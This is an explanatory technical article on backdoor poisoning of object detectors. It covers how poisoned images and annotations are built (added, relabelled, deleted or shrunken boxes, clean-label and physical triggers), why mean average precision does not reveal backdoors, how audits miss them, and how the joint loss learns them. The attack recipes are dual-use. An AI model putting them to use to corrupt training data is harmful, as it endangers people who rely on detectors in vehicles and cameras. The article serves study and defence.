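# Backdoors from poisoned training data in object detectors, and why mean average precision does not reveal them

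## Object detectors, mean average precision and backdoors

An object detector is a computer model, now almost always a neural network, that finds the objects in an image. It places a rectangular box around each object and gives the box a class, such as "person" or "stop sign", and a confidence score. Self-driving cars, surveillance cameras and robots depend on object detectors. Detectors learn from large collections of images in which people have marked the objects by hand. An attacker who adds altered images with false markings to the collection can teach the detector a hidden rule, called a backdoor. The trained detector works as its owner expects until a particular visual pattern, called the trigger, comes into view. It then makes a mistake that the attacker chose.

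Owners usually judge a detector by a single number, its mean average precision (mAP) on test images not used in training. A detector with a backdoor often scores about as well as one without.

### What a detector returns and how it learns

A training image's annotation is a list with one entry per object. In *BadDet*, a study of backdoors in detectors, Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) write each entry as five values: the class, then the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the top-left and bottom-right corners of the box around the object. The detector's output has the same form, with a confidence between 0 and 1 added to each box.

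Faster R-CNN, a detector used in much of the research on backdoors, works in two stages. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the paper that introduced backdoors of this kind, used it to find traffic signs. One network extracts visual features from the image, a second proposes regions that might hold a sign, and a third classifies each region as a type of sign or as background, meaning "not a traffic sign". One-stage detectors such as YOLOv3 skip the proposals and predict classes and coordinates directly.

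Training adjusts the network's weights, often many millions of them, so as to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. The loss measures how far the detector's predictions lie from the annotations. For a detector it has two parts, and the training program first has to decide which prediction answers to which annotated object, usually by how much their boxes overlap. A matched prediction then contributes an error for its class and an error for the position of its box. An unmatched prediction has no true box to compare with, so it contributes a class error alone, and the correct class for it is "background". In outline:

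loss = Σ (class error, over all predictions) + λ × Σ (box error, over matched predictions)

Here λ is a fixed number that sets the weight of position relative to class. The box error grows with the gap between the predicted and annotated coordinates. The class error is usually cross-entropy, which for a single prediction equals −log p, where p is the probability the detector gave to the correct class. The survey *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) points out that this error rises steeply for confident mistakes. The error is about 0.11 when the detector gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, but 4.6 when it gives a probability of 0.01. Some one-stage detectors have no background class, and training instead pushes a separate score for the presence of an object towards zero wherever no annotated object matches.

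Training checks a detector's predictions only against the annotations. Suppose an annotator forgets to mark a cyclist. A prediction that correctly boxes the cyclist then matches no annotation, so the loss counts it as an error, and training lowers the score of that prediction and others like it. An accidental omission does little harm among thousands of correctly marked cyclists. Deliberate false annotations can do more harm when they always accompany the same pattern, and attackers can choose from several kinds.

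Few users train a detector from scratch, because that takes a lot of data and computing. Most start from a model that someone else has trained on a large general dataset (pre-training) and continue training it on a smaller dataset of their own (fine-tuning). This works because much of what a network learns early on, such as how to pick out edges and simple shapes, is useful for almost any visual task. Chan and colleagues imitate this practice by pre-training detectors on COCO, which has 80 classes of everyday objects, and fine-tuning them on PASCAL VOC, which has 20. Fine-tuning may adjust all the weights or only some. In one common recipe, which Gu and colleagues followed when they adapted a network from American to Swedish traffic signs, the user retrains the last few layers from scratch and leaves the earlier ones unchanged.

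### From boxes to a score

Scoring a detector requires a rule for when a predicted box is close enough to the true one. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. IoU falls quickly as boxes move apart. If two boxes are each 100 pixels square and one is 20 pixels to the right of the other, they share 8,000 square pixels and together cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. An offset of a third of the width lowers it to 0.5.

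The evaluation handles one class at a time. It ranks all detections of that class across the test images by confidence and checks them in order, highest first. A detection is a true positive if its IoU with a true object of the class reaches a set threshold and no higher-ranked detection has already been matched to that object. Every other detection is a false positive, including repeats, so five boxes on the same car count as one true positive and four false positives. True objects left unmatched are false negatives. *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) describes the matching procedure as greedy, meaning that earlier matches are not revised.

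At each point in the list, precision is the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects found so far. Suppose the test images contain four cars and the detector returns five detections. From most to least confident, they are right, right, wrong, right and wrong.

| Rank | Verdict | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
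| 2 | right | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 3 | wrong | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 4 | right | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 5 | wrong | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Average precision (AP) condenses the last two columns into one number, the area under the curve of precision against recall. Before measuring the area, the evaluation replaces the precision at each level of recall by the best precision at that level or any higher one. The purpose, according to *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018), is to prevent wiggles in the curve. With four cars, recall rises in steps of 0.25. The first two steps have a precision of 1 and the third has 0.75. The detector never finds the fourth car, so the last step counts as 0:

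AP = 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) = 0.6875

The fifth detection is a mistake, but it does not affect the result, because false positives lower AP only when correct detections rank below them. A detector can therefore have any number of low-confidence errors at the bottom of its list without lowering its AP. AP also does not use a confidence threshold, although anyone who deploys the detector has to choose one.

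Evaluation programs differ slightly in how they measure the area. The PASCAL VOC challenge of 2007 averaged the precision at 11 evenly spaced levels of recall, and from 2010 VOC used the exact area. COCO averages the precision at 101 levels, as *A Ranking-based, Balanced Loss Function Unifying Classification and Localisation in Object Detection* (2020) also records. For the four cars, 11 points give 0.682 and 101 points give 0.691, a small difference.

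Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the AP values of all classes. Each class has the same weight, however many examples of it the test set contains, so a single class cannot change the mean much. If the AP of one of COCO's 80 classes fell from 0.6 to 0, the mAP would drop by 0.0075, or 0.75 points on the percentage scale that most papers use.

The score also depends on the IoU threshold. PASCAL VOC uses 0.5, while COCO averages the results at ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The box that is 20 pixels off has an IoU of 0.67, so it counts as correct under the VOC rule but passes only four of the ten COCO thresholds. A COCO-style score is therefore normally much lower than a VOC-style score for the same detector, and it falls when boxes are poorly placed as well as when objects are missed. Some authors call the COCO average "AP" and others call it "mAP". Nor does the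 dataset's name show which rule was used, since Chan and colleagues score at IoU 0.5 even on COCO images. A backdoored detector can be meaningfully compared with a clean one only if both are scored under the same rule.

### What counts as a backdoor

Gu and colleagues define a backdoored model by two conditions. First, the model must reach the accuracy that its user demands on held-out validation data. Second, on every input that contains the trigger, it must produce an output that the attacker chose and that differs from what an honestly trained model would produce. A user will reject a model that fails the first condition, even if it meets the second.

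Their definition concerns classifiers, which assign a single class to a whole image. A detector returns a list of boxes, so it can make more kinds of mistakes. The trigger may make an object disappear from the list, change its class, or add an object that isn't there. The trigger may be a small pattern pasted into the image file or a physical thing in front of the camera, and it may affect only the object that carries it or everything in view.

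Attack success rate is the share of triggered test cases in which the detector makes the mistake the attacker chose. Chan and colleagues define a case differently for each type of attack. For attacks that make objects appear from nothing, they count the triggers on which the detector places a box of the attacker's class, with confidence and IoU both above 0.5, and divide by the number of triggers. For attacks that change an object's class, they divide the number of boxes that switch to the attacker's class by the number of objects that belong to other classes. For attacks that make objects disappear, they count the objects of the chosen class whose confidence falls from above 0.5 to below it. A Faster R-CNN that they trained on poisoned COCO images reached 95.4 per cent for appearance and 80.0 per cent for disappearance. Unlike mAP, the rate includes a confidence cut-off. It has its own weaknesses,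 which is one reason to report how often the detector still finds the triggered object under its true class, as *BadDet+* (2026) does for attacks that change an object's class.

### Neighbouring attacks

Some other attacks on machine learning are easily confused with backdoors. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks on predictive models by the attacker's objective. It classes backdoor poisoning as an integrity violation, in which the attacker wants particular wrong outputs from a system that otherwise works.

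An adversarial example has the same objective as a backdoor, but the attacker leaves the training alone and alters an input until the finished model gets it wrong. Gu and colleagues compare such inputs to bugs in non-malicious models. In their example, earlier researchers had designed stickers that made a normally trained network misread a stop sign, and the design had to suit the weaknesses that the network happened to have. An attacker who can influence the training can pick any sticker, even a plain yellow Post-it note, and teach the network to respond to it. However, Vassilev and colleagues observe that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and test data. The attacker has to put the pattern into the dataset, and somebody later has to show it to the model.

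Poisoning can also make a model less accurate overall, which the taxonomy classes as an availability attack. Such attacks are usually visible in standard performance metrics, as Vassilev and colleagues note, because their purpose is to cause a large general loss of accuracy. A drop in mAP is therefore a reasonable sign of one. A third form, targeted poisoning, changes the model's output on a few inputs that the attacker selected in advance. It involves no trigger, so the attacker cannot reproduce the effect in a new scene by adding a sticker.

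### Who could plant one

An attacker who publishes a dataset needs the least access. Chan and colleagues describe one who alters a small portion of the images and annotations in a clean dataset, releases the result on the internet and does nothing more. Whoever downloads the data trains the detector with ordinary software, unaware of the changes. A contractor who draws bounding boxes for a company is in a similar position. They control the annotations and, if they also send back the image files, can alter the images too.

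Gu and colleagues considered two attackers with more direct access to the model. The first is an outside firm that receives a user's training data and network design and returns trained weights. The firm cannot change the design, and the user tests the weights on validation data that the firm never sees, but it can otherwise do anything, including add poisoned images, change the training settings, or set weights by hand. The second is a person who uploads a pre-trained model to a public repository, where others download it and fine-tune it for their own purposes. The buyer of a poisoned dataset still has the poisoned images and could in principle find them, whereas someone who downloads a model may have only the weights.

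It is hard to say how often these attacks happen outside laboratories. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because it requires some control over the training. The real incidents they list involve a chatbot, an email spam filter and a malware-scanning service, but no object detectors.

### BadNets

The taxonomy credits *BadNets* as the first backdoor poisoning attack. Gu and colleagues began with a small network that reads handwritten digits. They added copies of training images with a few bright pixels, or just one, in the bottom right corner, and labelled each copy as the next digit up. The network then misread more than 99 per cent of marked digits as intended. Its average error on unmarked digits was 0.48 per cent, slightly below the 0.50 per cent of a network trained without the marked copies.

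They then used Faster R-CNN with a dataset of 8,612 images of American traffic signs, divided into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They added a trigger to images of stop signs and relabelled those signs as speed-limit signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. Depending on the trigger, the networks classified between 90.3 and 94.2 per cent of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. They also stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and one of the networks classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

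Gu and colleagues put backdoors in a detector, but reported how accurately it classified signs and gave no mAP. Their backdoors always made it report the wrong class. Five years later, *BadDet* introduced backdoors that make a detector miss objects or report objects that aren't there. In Gu and colleagues' tests, average accuracy on clean images was 90.0 per cent for the network without a backdoor and 89.3, 87.1 and 90.2 per cent for the three with one, which they judged close enough to pass a validation test. But in the network with the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the class the backdoor makes it report, fell from 88.3 to 76.3 per cent, while average accuracy fell by less than three points.

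## How a poisoned training set is labelled

In *BadDet*, Chan and colleagues describe an attacker who only publishes a dataset, and so has to put the whole backdoor into its images and annotations. The attacker in *Twin Trigger Generative Networks for Backdoor Attacks against Object Detection* (2024) does not know the detector's architecture, loss or training method.

### The formal definition

Let D be a clean training set of pairs (x, Y), where x is an image and Y its list of annotated objects. The attacker picks a subset S of these pairs and applies two functions to each. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *DETOUR*, call them T, which puts the trigger into the image, and η, which rewrites the annotation. The poisoned dataset is the union of what the attacker left alone and what the attacker changed:

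D_poisoned = (D \ S) ∪ { (T(x), η(Y)) : (x, Y) ∈ S }

The poisoning rate ρ = |S| / |D| is the fraction of the training set D that belongs to the altered subset S. The detector then trains on all of D with the ordinary detection loss.

For a digital trigger, T usually blends the trigger into the image. Each new pixel is α times the trigger's pixel plus (1 − α) times the original pixel, with α set to 0 outside the patch. At α = 1 the trigger completely hides the pixels beneath it. Chan and colleagues mostly used 0.5, which leaves them half visible. The choice of η determines which error the detector learns to make.

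### Four changes to one street scene

*BadDet* introduced four versions of η. Our example is a street scene of 640 by 480 pixels with a pedestrian, a car and a stop sign. The attacker's target class is "person", as in most of Chan and colleagues' experiments. Each entry gives the class and the two corners of the box, as before.

| Version | Where the trigger goes | Annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | nowhere | (person, 100, 200, 160, 380), (car, 250, 220, 450, 340), (stop sign, 520, 120, 560, 160) |
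| Added box | on empty road, at (300, 390) | (person, 100, 200, 160, 380), (car, 250, 220, 450, 340), (stop sign, 520, 120, 560, 160), (person, 290, 365, 320, 425) |
| Changed class, triggered objects | top-left corners of the car and the stop sign | (person, 100, 200, 160, 380), (person, 250, 220, 450, 340), (person, 520, 120, 560, 160) |
| Changed class, every object | top-left corner of the image | (person, 100, 200, 160, 380), (person, 250, 220, 450, 340), (person, 520, 120, 560, 160) |
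| Deleted box | top-left corner of the pedestrian's box | (car, 250, 220, 450, 340), (stop sign, 520, 120, 560, 160) |

Here the added box, falsely labelled as a person, is 30 by 60 pixels and centred on a trigger 10 pixels square, so most of the box contains plain road.

The two changed-class versions, which Chan and colleagues call regional and global, produce identical annotations and differ only in the number and position of the triggers. In the regional version, they put a trigger on every object outside the target class, so no poisoned image shows a triggered car beside an untriggered stop sign that keeps its label. *BadDet+* repeats the attack but poisons exactly one object per image, so if the trigger were on the car, only the car's annotation would change.

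In *Dynamic Mask-Based Backdoor Attack Against Vision AI Models*, Dridi, Bennaceur and Ben Hassouna (2026) marked pictures of the deadly mushroom *Amanita phalloides* and replaced its class number with that of *Russula delica*, an edible species. They left the bounding boxes unchanged.

Later attacks use other versions of η. Liu and colleagues include one that changes each class into the next in a fixed cycle. *ShrinkBox* (Shahzad, Hanif and colleagues, 2025) keeps every object and class and only makes boxes smaller. Driver-assistance software can estimate the distance to a car from the size of its box, so a smaller box makes the car seem farther away. In one example, the box loses 34 per cent of its area. The same cut would reduce the car's box in the street scene from 200 by 120 pixels to about 162 by 97.

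### Why a deleted box is a label

An ordinary detection dataset has no way to mark a region as "unknown", so deleting a pedestrian's entry trains the detector to treat that pedestrian as background. The same happens when an annotator forgets to mark a cyclist.

*Attacking by Aligning* (Cheng, Hu and Cheng, 2023) shows where this happens in the YOLO family of detectors. The network divides the image into a grid, and each cell proposes several candidate boxes with confidence scores. Training pulls a candidate's score towards its IoU with the true box if the candidate is responsible for an annotated object, and towards 0 otherwise. The error is the squared difference between the score and its target, times a fixed weight.

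Suppose a candidate around the pedestrian has a score of 0.9 and an IoU of 0.8 with the pedestrian's box. The squared difference is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 if the annotation is intact. If the attacker deletes the annotation, the IoU becomes 0, the squared difference rises to (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, and training pushes the score down strongly. Deleting the box works like labelling it "background", so *BadDet+* treats disappearance as a special case of misclassification, with background as the target class.

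Luo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection*, get a similar result without removing the object's entry. They keep its class and centre but set its width and height to 0. They do this to randomly chosen objects of any class, whereas *BadDet* deletes the entries of only one class. *BadDet+* reports phantom boxes and duplicate detections around triggered objects in detectors trained with zero-sized boxes, and suggests that these boxes are the likely cause.

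The effect of deleting boxes also depends on the detector. In *Dangerous Cloak*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2022) left out the boxes for people wearing a certain T-shirt. On average, the wearer then went undetected in 14 per cent of test frames with Faster R-CNN, against about 98 per cent with YOLOv3. Their explanation is that Faster R-CNN's region proposal stage trains on a sample of candidate regions, usually 256, and draws its background examples at random, so the unlabelled person, a small part of a large background, is seldom included. Chan and colleagues made Faster R-CNN miss people in 67 per cent of cases on PASCAL VOC images, but they had poisoned 20 per cent of the training images, compared with about 3 per cent for Ma and colleagues. The amount of poison may explain part of the difference between the two studies' Faster R-CNN results.

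### Attacks that leave every annotation intact

Cheng and colleagues use no false annotations. They define a clean-label attack as one that alters only images, so each annotation file still lists the objects a person can see. In the notation above, η returns Y unchanged.

To make objects disappear, attackers scatter copies of the trigger over the background, outside every annotated box. In the street scene, the patches would land on the road and the sky, and all three entries would remain correct. Training pushes confidence towards 0 in those places, so the detector learns to associate the patch with background. If someone later sticks the patch on a pedestrian, the detector tends to treat that region as background too. This works for objects of any class, because the detector did not learn to link the patch to a particular class. A YOLOv3 trained on such images missed 93.5 per cent of the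 triggered objects that it could otherwise find.

To make a detector report objects that aren't there, Cheng and colleagues put the patch on correctly annotated objects of their chosen target class, hair dryers. The detector learns to associate the patch with hair dryers and later reports one wherever the patch appears.

*Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes an attack that exploits the way training programs normally rescale images before the network receives them. An attacker can construct an image that shows one road at full size and a different one after rescaling. The annotation is correct for the full-size image but wrong for the rescaled version that the network trains on. The attack targets lane detectors, which trace lane boundaries rather than draw boxes, but object detectors also rescale their images.

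### Ordinary objects as triggers

Ma and colleagues used a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear on it, sold online for about $3.50, as the trigger. They filmed three volunteers indoors and outdoors, cut the videos into frames and drew a box around everyone except the person in the blue shirt. They did draw boxes around volunteers wearing the same shirt in black or yellow, so the detector had to learn the combination of blue cloth and bear. The detectors found the wearer normally when the person walked away from the camera and the bear was out of sight.

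T leaves the pixels of these 502 photographs unchanged because the trigger was already in the scene when they were taken. The only manipulation is the missing boxes. Liu and colleagues also chose an everyday object, a mug, but they photographed it separately and inserted it into existing images. *TransCAB* (2022) combines a natural trigger with intact annotations, so there are no missing boxes to reveal the poisoning.

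### What an annotation audit would catch

An annotation audit compares each image with its list of objects. The easiest changes to find are added boxes, such as one labelled "person" around a patch of road, and obvious wrong labels, such as a car labelled "person". Wrong labels are harder to find when the classes need expert knowledge. Few inspectors could tell that a mushroom labelled *Russula delica* is really *Amanita phalloides*. For such classes, Shahzad and colleagues are too optimistic in believing that a quick scan of the dataset would expose all four of *BadDet*'s changes.

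Researchers disagree about whether an inspector would notice deleted boxes. Cheng and colleagues think an inspector will easily notice that an image contains more objects than its annotation. Luo and colleagues expect the deletions to pass because honest annotators also miss objects, especially in crowded images, but they did not test this on inspectors. Ma and colleagues add that auditing is tedious, that buyers of data may skip it, and that those who do audit tolerate some noise. A pedestrian's missing box is much easier to notice among three objects than among thirty. An inspector who compared the unmarked people side by side would also notice that they all wore the same shirt, a pattern that honest mistakes would not show.

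Shrunken boxes are harder to catch. A box that keeps its centre and loses 34 per cent of its area still has an IoU of 0.66 with the original, so an automated audit that compared the annotations with a trusted detector's boxes at the usual threshold of 0.5 would accept it. However, Shahzad and colleagues paste a picture of a Pokéball, 40 per cent as high as the box, onto the centre of each poisoned car, so anyone who looks at the photographs as well as the boxes has a good chance of seeing it.

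An annotation audit does not detect the attack by Cheng and colleagues, because every annotation is true. However, in their main experiments with Faster R-CNN, they put five visible patches into every training image, which someone inspecting the images could hardly overlook. Rescaled images need to be inspected at the size the network receives.

Most audits of large datasets can cover only a sample. If a share ρ of the images is poisoned, a random sample of n images includes at least one poisoned image with probability 1 − (1 − ρ)ⁿ. For 100 images, this probability is 99 per cent when ρ is 5 per cent, but only 15 per cent when ρ is 0.16 per cent, the rate in the hair-dryer attack. Even if the sample includes a poisoned image, the inspector still has to recognise it.

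### What the poisoning rate counts

The meaning of the rate |S| / |D| depends on what the sets contain. Chan and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues count images. Luo and colleagues write the same fraction, but in their notation each element of the dataset is "the image of an object", so they count objects. In a dataset of 1,000 images with seven objects each, a poisoning rate of 5 per cent means 50 poisoned images by the first count and 350 poisoned objects by the second.

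| What the rate counts | Poisoned images | Objects with a false label |
|---|---|---|
| Images, one object changed in each | 50 | 50 |
| Images, every object changed | 50 | up to 350 |
| Objects, chosen at random | about 300 | 350 |

The same 5 per cent can thus describe datasets that differ sixfold in poisoned images and sevenfold in false labels.

Other definitions of the poisoning rate are even less like a share of the dataset. Shahzad and colleagues define it as a share of eligible cars, which are those 10 to 60 metres away, inside the frame and not too hidden. Their training set has 14,800 such cars among 35,450 annotated objects in 6,699 images. A rate of 4 per cent is therefore 592 cars, or 1.7 per cent of all objects, and could affect up to 8.8 per cent of the images. *BadDet+* defines the rate for Morph, an attack that pastes extra objects into empty parts of a scene, as the probability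 of adding an object with a trigger to an empty grid cell. The number of poisoned objects therefore depends on how empty the scenes are.

The denominator of the poisoning rate can also vary. Luo and colleagues replace the chosen images with altered versions, whereas Chan and colleagues' formula, read literally, adds the altered images to the complete clean dataset. With 10,000 clean images and a stated rate of 10 per cent, adding them gives 1,000 poisoned images out of 11,000, or 9.1 per cent.

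A poisoning rate may also be low because the chosen class is rare. When Chan and colleagues switched their disappearance attack from people to sheep, which appear in far fewer images, the rate fell from 20 per cent to 1 per cent. Cheng and colleagues' 0.16 per cent is only about 190 of COCO's 118,000 training images, but those images contain every annotated hair dryer in the training set.

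## The joint loss on clean and poisoned images

Ordinary training software computes a single loss over clean and poisoned images together. Lowering that loss gives the detector both its normal behaviour and its backdoor.

### One loss, two averages

Suppose a dataset has N images, n of them poisoned. Training minimises the average detection loss over all N images. Adding up the clean and the poisoned images separately does not change the total, so

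average over all images = (N − n)/N × average over clean images + n/N × average over poisoned images

The fraction n/N is the poisoning rate ρ, and the equation becomes the joint loss:

L_joint = (1 − ρ) × L_clean + ρ × L_poison

Nobody has to write this formula into the program, and the same arithmetic would split the loss between daytime and night-time photographs. Liu and colleagues write the joint loss as two sums, one over clean images with their true annotations and one over poisoned images with altered ones. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) uses the weighted form in a mathematical study of simple classifiers and adds a term that penalises large model weights.

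The poison loss also includes true annotations. In the street scene with the deleted pedestrian, the car and the stop sign keep their true entries, so the poisoned image still trains the detector to find them. The false part of the annotation therefore has less influence than one would expect from ρ.

Training programs process the images in small random batches. With 16 images per batch and a poisoning rate of 5 per cent, 44 per cent of batches contain no poisoned images, and in the rest more than 5 per cent of the images are poisoned. Over many batches, the training steps average out to those of the joint loss.

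### Two gradients

Training lowers the loss by following its gradient, a list with one slope for each weight in the network. A slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises, and each training step moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients:

∇L_joint = (1 − ρ) × ∇L_clean + ρ × ∇L_poison

The size of each part depends on how wrong the detector currently is. With cross-entropy, the slope of the error with respect to a class's score is the probability that the detector gives the class, minus 1 if it is the annotated class. If the detector calls a car "car" with probability 0.98, the slope for the "car" score is −0.02 when the annotation is also "car" and 0.98 when it is another class.

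A detector that starts from random weights does badly on both clean and poisoned images, so both gradients are large at first. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tracks both tasks during the training of image classifiers and shows that the classifiers learn the backdoor within a few passes over the data and the clean task more gradually. This is probably because the trigger looks the same in every poisoned image. According to *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), the gradients from an unchanging trigger add up across a batch and give a strong, steady signal. Photographs of cars differ from one another, so their gradients partly cancel.

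When a clean detector is fine-tuned on poisoned data, the clean gradient starts close to zero because of the earlier training. The detector also recognises triggered objects correctly and with high confidence, so these detections are confident errors under the poisoned annotations. The poison gradient is therefore large from the first step and can outweigh the clean one even when ρ is small.

The attacker in *BadDet+* starts from a trained detector. For COCO, the attacker takes publicly available weights and continues training at a tenth of the usual learning rate (the step size). For a dataset of traffic signs, the attacker first trains a clean detector and then fine-tunes it with poisoned data. When a user fine-tunes a COCO detector on a poisoned dataset with new classes, the clean gradient is large too, because the detector still has to learn those classes.

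### A model with two features

A very small model shows how the two gradients interact. It looks at one region of an image and computes

score = w·u + v·m

where u is +1 if the region shows a person and −1 if it shows a car, and m is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is not. A positive score means "person". Training can change only w and v. The loss for one case is log(1 + e^(−y × score)), where y is +1 for the label "person" and −1 for "car". This is cross-entropy for two classes.

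Let the model start at w = 4 and v = 0. It tells people from cars and does not respond to the trigger. Every clean case has a score of 4 or −4 with the correct sign, so the clean loss is log(1 + e^−4) = 0.018. The poisoned cases are cars that carry the trigger and the label "person". Their score is −4, so the poison loss is log(1 + e^4) = 4.018. At a poisoning rate of 5 per cent,

L_joint = 0.95 × 0.018 + 0.05 × 4.018 = 0.218

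The poisoned cases are 5 per cent of the data but account for 92 per cent of the loss.

If v is raised to 8 and w stays at 4, a triggered car scores −4 + 8 = 4 and the poison loss falls to 0.018, so the model has a complete backdoor. No clean score changes, because v is multiplied by m, which is 0 in a clean image. The clean loss is therefore still 0.018.

Chan and colleagues similarly describe their disappearance attack as a trigger that offsets the person's features. They also checked that their patches did not just hide people from view, and found that clean detectors missed fewer than 5 per cent of people with the same patches on them.

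Training does not go straight from v = 0 to v = 8, however. The slopes of the joint loss at the starting point are

slope for w = 0.95 × (−0.018) + 0.05 × 0.982 = +0.032

slope for v = 0.05 × (−0.982) = −0.049

The first step therefore raises v and lowers w. A triggered car has a score of −4 because of w, and a smaller w brings that score closer to the false label. The clean cases resist the change, but they are already nearly perfect and their slope is tiny. With a learning rate of 0.1, the path looks like this:

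| Step | w | v | Clean loss | Poison loss | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0 | 0.018 | 4.02 | 0.218 |
| about 520 | 3.23 | 2.3 | 0.039 | 1.27 | 0.100 |
| about 880 | 3.38 | 3.4 | 0.033 | 0.69 | 0.066 |
| about 1,900 | 4.00 | 5.1 | 0.018 | 0.28 | 0.031 |

The clean loss doubles before it recovers. It starts to recover once the fall in w has made the clean gradient larger and the rise in v has made the poison gradient smaller. The model starts to call triggered cars "person" at about step 880, when v overtakes w. It never misclassifies a clean case, because w stays positive, so accuracy on clean cases would not show the temporary rise in loss.

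The recovery looks less complete when compared with training on clean data alone. After the same 1,900 steps, a model trained that way would reach w = 5.5 and a clean loss of 0.004, less than a quarter of the poisoned model's.

The recovery also depends on v growing without penalty. Detector training commonly includes weight decay, which adds a penalty proportional to the squares of the weights. If its strength is set so that training on clean data alone settles at exactly w = 4, then at a poisoning rate of 5 per cent the joint loss, including weight decay, has its minimum at about w = 3.34 and v = 3.94. The backdoor still works, since a triggered car scores +0.6, but the clean loss stays at 0.035, nearly twice its original value. The solution with v = 8 is still possible, but its total loss is now higher than at this minimum.

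### The same dip in other networks

Researchers in continual learning, which trains a network on one task after another, have observed a similar dip in real networks. A common method mixes stored examples of the old tasks into the training data for the new one. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) tested networks trained this way after every training step rather than only at the end of each task. Accuracy on the old tasks dropped sharply at each switch and then partly or fully recovered. They call this the stability gap and attribute it to the same imbalance. The gradient for the old examples is close to zero when the new task begins, so the first steps are almost entirely determined by the new task. The gradient for the old examples grows only after the network has got worse at them.

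The temporary drop in accuracy can be much larger than the lasting one. In one experiment, De Lange and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits and then twice rotated all the digits by a fixed angle. When they increased the angle from 10 to 80 degrees, the lowest accuracy on earlier tasks during training fell from 94.3 to 69.2 per cent. Tests of the finished network alone would have shown only a 6.6-point fall in average accuracy.

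The dips also depend on the optimizer. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) reports the clearest dips with Adam and with momentum, which carry part of earlier steps into later ones and so overshoot when the task changes. Plain gradient descent stayed closer to the true gradient.

These experiments make a temporary dip plausible when someone fine-tunes a clean detector on poisoned data, but they do not indicate its size. They did not involve backdoors or object detectors, and their new tasks were whole sets of classes or new kinds of images rather than a few per cent of altered pictures.

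### Class errors and box errors

The attacker's changes affect a detector's class error and box error differently:

| Change to the annotation | Class error | Box error |
|---|---|---|
| Added box | target changes from background to the false class | new error, for the position of the false box |
| Changed class | target changes from the true to the false class | same as before |
| Deleted box | target changes from the true class to background | no longer counted |
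| Smaller box | same as before | target changes to the smaller box |

When the poisoned labels change only a car's class, the clean and poisoned images give the detector conflicting targets for the class but not for the box, whereas labels that only shrink the box create a conflict in the box coordinates alone.

A real detector also makes many predictions for each image, and the poison gradient depends on how training matches them to objects. *BadDet+* compares two designs. DINO, a transformer-based detector, matches each object to a single prediction, which receives the whole gradient from a false class. Faster R-CNN and the one-stage detector FCOS match an object to several overlapping predictions and spread the gradient across them. Some of those predictions may keep the true class, in which case the detector reports both "car" and "person" for the same triggered car. When the poison deletes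 a pedestrian's box, the pedestrian's predictions are trained as background along with a huge number of others, so they contribute only a small share of the gradient. *BadDet+* offers these explanations for its results but does not test them one at a time.

DINO and FCOS use focal loss, which multiplies each cross-entropy error by a factor, commonly (1 − q)², where q is the probability the detector gives to the annotated answer. In the two-feature model at its starting point, focal loss would multiply the clean error by 0.0003 and the poison error by 0.96, making the initial imbalance between the two gradients even greater than with cross-entropy. Later in training, focal loss also weakens the poison gradient, because the factor shrinks as the detector learns to match the false annotations on triggered objects.

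### Does the penalty in BadDet+ leave clean predictions alone?

*BadDet+* includes a mathematical argument that a backdoor can leave clean predictions intact. The attack it considers is stronger than plain poisoning because the attacker controls the training and adds a penalty to the ordinary loss. The penalty applies to every prediction that overlaps a triggered object and still gives the object's true class a high score. For a score z and a threshold τ, it is log(1 + e^(z − τ)). With τ = 0, this equals the binary cross-entropy loss for an absent class, so if a detector uses that loss for classification, deleting a triggered object's box from the training labels already applies the same penalty.

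The argument treats the detector as a fixed feature extractor followed by one adjustable layer. The extractor turns each prediction into a list of features, h, and the score of a class is the sum of those features times the class's weights. Proposition G.1 derives the gradient of the penalty with respect to these weights:

gradient = σ(z − τ) × h

Here σ turns a score into a number between 0 and 1, which is near 1 while the true class scores high and near 0 once its score is well below the threshold. Training therefore lowers the true class's score on triggered objects until lowering it further barely reduces the loss.

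In Proposition G.6, the features of a triggered object are h = h_clean + t, where h_clean comes from the object and t from the trigger. Without a trigger, t is zero. According to the proposition, training changes the weights only along the trigger features, so clean predictions are preserved "to first order", meaning that a small disturbance has an even smaller effect on them. In the two-feature model, this would mean that only v changes.

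The conclusion does not follow, because the proof treats the gradient of the penalty as proportional to t, while in Proposition G.1 it is proportional to h, which includes h_clean. The clean part would drop out only if it averaged to zero over the triggered objects, and there is no reason it should. A person with a sticker still looks like a person, and the objects that the detector recognises most confidently count most in the average. In the two-feature model, the slopes of the poison loss for w and v have the same magnitude, 0.982, and opposite signs.

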